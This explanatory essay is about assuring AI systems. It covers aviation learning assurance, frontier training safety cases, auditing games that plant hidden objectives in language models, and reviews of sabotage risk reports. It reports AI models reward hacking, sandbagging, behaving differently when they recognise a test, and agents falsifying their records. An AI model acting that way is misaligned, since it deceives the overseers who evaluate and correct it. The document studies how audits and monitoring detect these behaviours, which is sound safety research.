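In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety cases for a much harder, hypothetical situation in which developers can't rule out that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, or that it could deliberately do badly in tests of its abilities and undermine monitoring. Good behaviour in a test then proves little by itself, because the model might behave differently elsewhere. This is the main reason developers want evidence from inside the network. Feakins and colleagues, who approach the subject from conventional safety engineering, see limits in the safety cases alignment researchers have proposed so far.

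### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation has a long tradition of safety arguments, and its European regulator treats explaining an AI system and assuring it as separate tasks. Engineers show that conventional aircraft software is safe through *development assurance*, in which they write requirements and check at each stage that the design meets them. This method does not work for a neural network, because individual weights do not correspond to requirements.

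EASA therefore proposes *learning assurance*, which is all the planned and systematic work that shows, with adequate confidence, that errors in a learning process have been found and corrected. The trained component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise to data it hasn't seen, and be robust. Much of the evidence concerns the data. For example, a company seeking approval for a camera system that guides landings would have to show that its pictures of runways are correct and represent the conditions the aircraft will meet, such as dusk, rain or worn paint. It would also have to define those conditions, because the evidence doesn't apply outside them.

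None of this requires explaining individual outputs. The landing system could have good learning assurance even if a pilot never received an explanation of why it classified a grey strip as a runway.

The separation isn't complete, however. EASA at first treated learning assurance and explainability as separate "building blocks". It later grouped development explainability with learning assurance under AI assurance, and put operational explainability under human factors. This split fits the needs EASA lists for each group. Developers, certifiers and investigators want to establish how inputs cause outputs, find the model's boundaries and detect bias, while pilots and controllers want to anticipate what the system will do and understand its actions. So explanations can count as evidence for assurance, but mostly the detailed ones that engineers study before approval and after accidents.

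EASA has a further building block, safety risk mitigation, which assumes that people may not always be able to explain an AI system well enough and that something else must then deal with the remaining risk. This could be a conventional system that overrides unsafe commands. At first, EASA will also not accept supervised machine-learning components in aircraft at the two highest assurance levels, A and B, which are for the most safety-critical functions. For unsupervised learning, it will accept nothing above level D.

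The paper EASA presented in Kuala Lumpur bases the amount of assurance an AI tool needs on how people use its output. The rule covers tools that approved aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies everything it produces. If people rely on its output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool must be qualified, to a standard that rises with the risk.

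The bank would need little assurance about its assistant if the analyst investigated every alert from scratch, but then the assistant would save her hardly any time. The danger is that she treats reading the explanation as a check on the recommendation. The same system produces both, so she would need to look at something else, such as the invoice, to verify the recommendation independently.

### Safety cases for training a model

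The companies that build the largest language models have started to use the language of safety engineering. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, but for now OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of AI capability brings new complexity.

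The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, as technical safeguards, developers should ensure that training doesn't reward models for cheating, contain the models in secure environments, and monitor what they do. Monitoring should catch nearly all misaligned actions as they happen and be able to pause a run automatically. OpenAI also wants developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, with limits beyond which a run can't continue.

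Two of the recommendations protect the value of explanations as evidence. The automatic graders used in training shouldn't see a model's chain of thought, since training would otherwise reward the model for making its reasoning look good. Developers should also store transcripts in a form that nobody can alter, which would have helped METR with the agents that falsified their records.

By November OpenAI had gone from proposing safety cases to using them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among the company's new processes and says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. During research OpenAI relies heavily on containment, with no live internet access, because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". In Clymer's terms, the safety argument at this stage rests mostly on control. As the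 model gets more access, the argument depends more on alignment, for which evidence is hardest to obtain.

The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and don't cover deployment. A bank that buys access to a model with an excellent training safety case would learn that the training was unlikely to do harm. It would still have to make its own safety case for using the model on payment alerts, with its own data and staff.

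### Searching for behaviour that somebody planted

Interpretability can support a claim that a model is trustworthy only if it can find bad behaviour when there is some. Researchers test this by training a model to have a hidden fault and asking investigators who don't know the fault to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an *auditing game* using a model with a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how people score its work. Three of the four teams of human investigators found the objective. This is encouraging, but four teams are too few to estimate how often an audit would succeed, and investigators can't repeat the game once they know the answer. In another game that year, investigators who could only converse with the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

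In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the investigator to get round the shortage of players. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. One copy defers to users who are wrong, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally.

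The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some copies of the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with as many ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described evaluations of the model and reported the behaviour. The models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again in two ways, one of which explicitly penalised confessions. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession, this produced 56 models.

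The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. In most set-ups it also had one extra tool. It worked until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any of the ten was right. Each combination of model and tool got 16 attempts. These are some of the averages:

| Extra tool | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw text for the model to continue, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
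| The model writes the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forced openings for the model's reply, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without examining the network's internals. They take the model out of its usual role and use a second model to generate a large variety of prompts. Without those prompts, they did no better than plain chat.

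Tools that use activations helped in some cases. On the easiest models to audit, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessions, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training. On models with the stricter training, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, the average success rate across all set-ups was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

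Extra evidence can make an investigator worse. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those. The agent also failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder picked out features related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. The doctors who saw heatmaps had a similar problem.

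When the agent did follow up the evidence, the tools could help a lot. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In the easiest version, the agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts with plain chat, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle. It found it in 15 with each of two of the prompt-only tools.

These models may be easier to audit than real ones, because narrow training of this kind leaves a compact trace, while a fault that develops over the whole of training might be more spread out. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and the researchers expect the gap between tools and agents to narrow as agents improve. They also warn that results from one way of planting behaviour often don't carry over to another, and nobody knows which kind of planted behaviour a naturally occurring fault would resemble.

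Assurance depends mostly on how much confidence an audit that finds nothing should give. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models have a hidden fault, and an audit finds 58% of the faults and never raises a false alarm. It misses 42 faulty models and clears 942 in all, so the risk that a cleared model is faulty is 4.5%, down from 10% before the audit. If the audit finds only 22% of the faults, the risk falls to 8%. Either reduction is useful but far from a guarantee. The assumption of no false alarms is also generous. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would flag a sound model.

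Repeating the audit might not help much, and adding a second method with different blind spots seems more useful. No internal tool helped to find the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, but having the model write the user's messages exposed it in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to test how it treated such users.

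### Internal evidence in system cards and risk reports

Developers already use activations in their published assessments, mostly to check whether a model behaved well only because it recognised the tests. For this purpose, they steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to weaken its awareness of being tested, and searched Mythos 5.2's activations for suspicions of being tested that it hadn't written down.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tests, but in 6% when developers suppress its awareness of being tested. The 1% would then be a poor estimate of how often it misbehaves in real use. If the rate instead stayed at 1%, the original figure would be more credible, provided the suppression worked. In a safety case, this internal evidence removes an objection to the behavioural evidence but doesn't replace it.

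Anthropic collects such evidence in risk reports, which resemble safety cases, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic extended this claim to future models within a stated scope, much as applicants to EASA declare the conditions under which their evidence applies.

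A later report made the argument for Claude Opus 4.6. METR read an unredacted version and thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly but would benefit from more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

METR was more critical of a different argument about the same model. Anthropic's February 2026 report claims there is very little risk that Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, will cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the report doesn't adequately support this claim. A safety case has to show that a system is safe, so it fails if its conclusion is unsupported, even if the claim is true. When METR (2026) published the review in May, it also released an updated version and said it expected Anthropic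 to change the public report accordingly.

A reviewer can raise such objections only with access to the relevant material, and for these reviews Anthropic supplied unpublished documents. Reviewers don't always get such access. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the trust that helps govern the company could have requested an external review of Anthropic's risk report for August 2026 but had not done so. That report also covers events only up to 15 July. Anthropic disclosed the first attacks by its own models later that month, so by August the assessment was already missing something important.

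### Can interpretability provide assurance?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set an ambitious goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He hoped for something like a brain scan for AI, with a high chance of revealing problems such as a tendency to deceive. Developers train these systems without designing their inner workings, so in his view they can't be confident about what the systems will do until they can look inside and understand those workings.

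Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disagreed soon afterwards in the post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Current tools make errors and leave part of the network's computation unexplained. An investigator who finds no sign of deception therefore can't tell whether there is none or the tools missed it. Nanda doesn't expect tests of behaviour to be reliable either. He would use interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

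The benefit of layering checks depends on how independent they are. If three checks each miss half of all faults, 12.5% of faults get past all three when the misses are independent, but 50% do when the checks all miss the same faults. AuditBench gives some support to Nanda's approach, because different tools found different behaviours. It gives less support to Amodei's timetable, although tools and agents have improved since, and a test with planted faults can't settle what will be possible in 2027.

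Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a broader criticism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). A large model contains so much information that they doubt anyone could compress its workings into an account short enough for a person to understand. They also argue that years of effort on mechanisms have produced little of practical use. They prefer to study patterns spread across the whole network, which people can read and change without knowing what each part does, much as people explain the weather without tracking every molecule.

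Researchers now agree on much of this. DeepMind's and Anthropic's teams have both moved away from seeking complete understanding, and probes and steering are close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. The compression argument is a strong argument against a full account of a model, but a safety case doesn't always need one. A claim such as "the assistant never sends customer data outside the bank" might depend on only a small part of the system, and might be easier to support with a firewall than with any knowledge of the neural network.

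A few researchers have tried to prove mathematically that a network performs well, which would give stronger assurance than a scan. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt, and it studied networks that pick the largest number from a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million (64⁴) possible lists, so a computer can prove how accurate the network is by trying them all. Trying every list soon becomes impossible with longer lists or larger networks.

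Someone who understands the mechanism can use a shorter proof. For example, if the network gives larger numbers more weight, one calculation about those weights can cover many lists at once. The proof then guarantees a minimum accuracy. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that better understanding gave shorter proofs, and that more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave tighter guarantees.

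But the networks were tiny, single-layer versions of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Even these had small irregularities that nobody could explain. A proof has to assume the worst about each one, and the worst cases add up until the guarantee is too weak to be useful. A model with dozens of layers would have far more irregularities.

A proof also needs an exact statement of what the network should do, such as "pick the largest number". "Stop the payments that ought to be stopped" isn't exact enough. The bank could state some narrower requirements exactly, such as that changing a customer's surname must never change the recommendation. With a scorecard, it can prove this by checking that neither the surname nor anything derived from it is an input. With a language model that reads the whole file, the bank would have to change surnames in a sample of files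 and count how often the recommendation changed. If it never changed in 300 files, the upper limit on how often it changes would again be about 1%.
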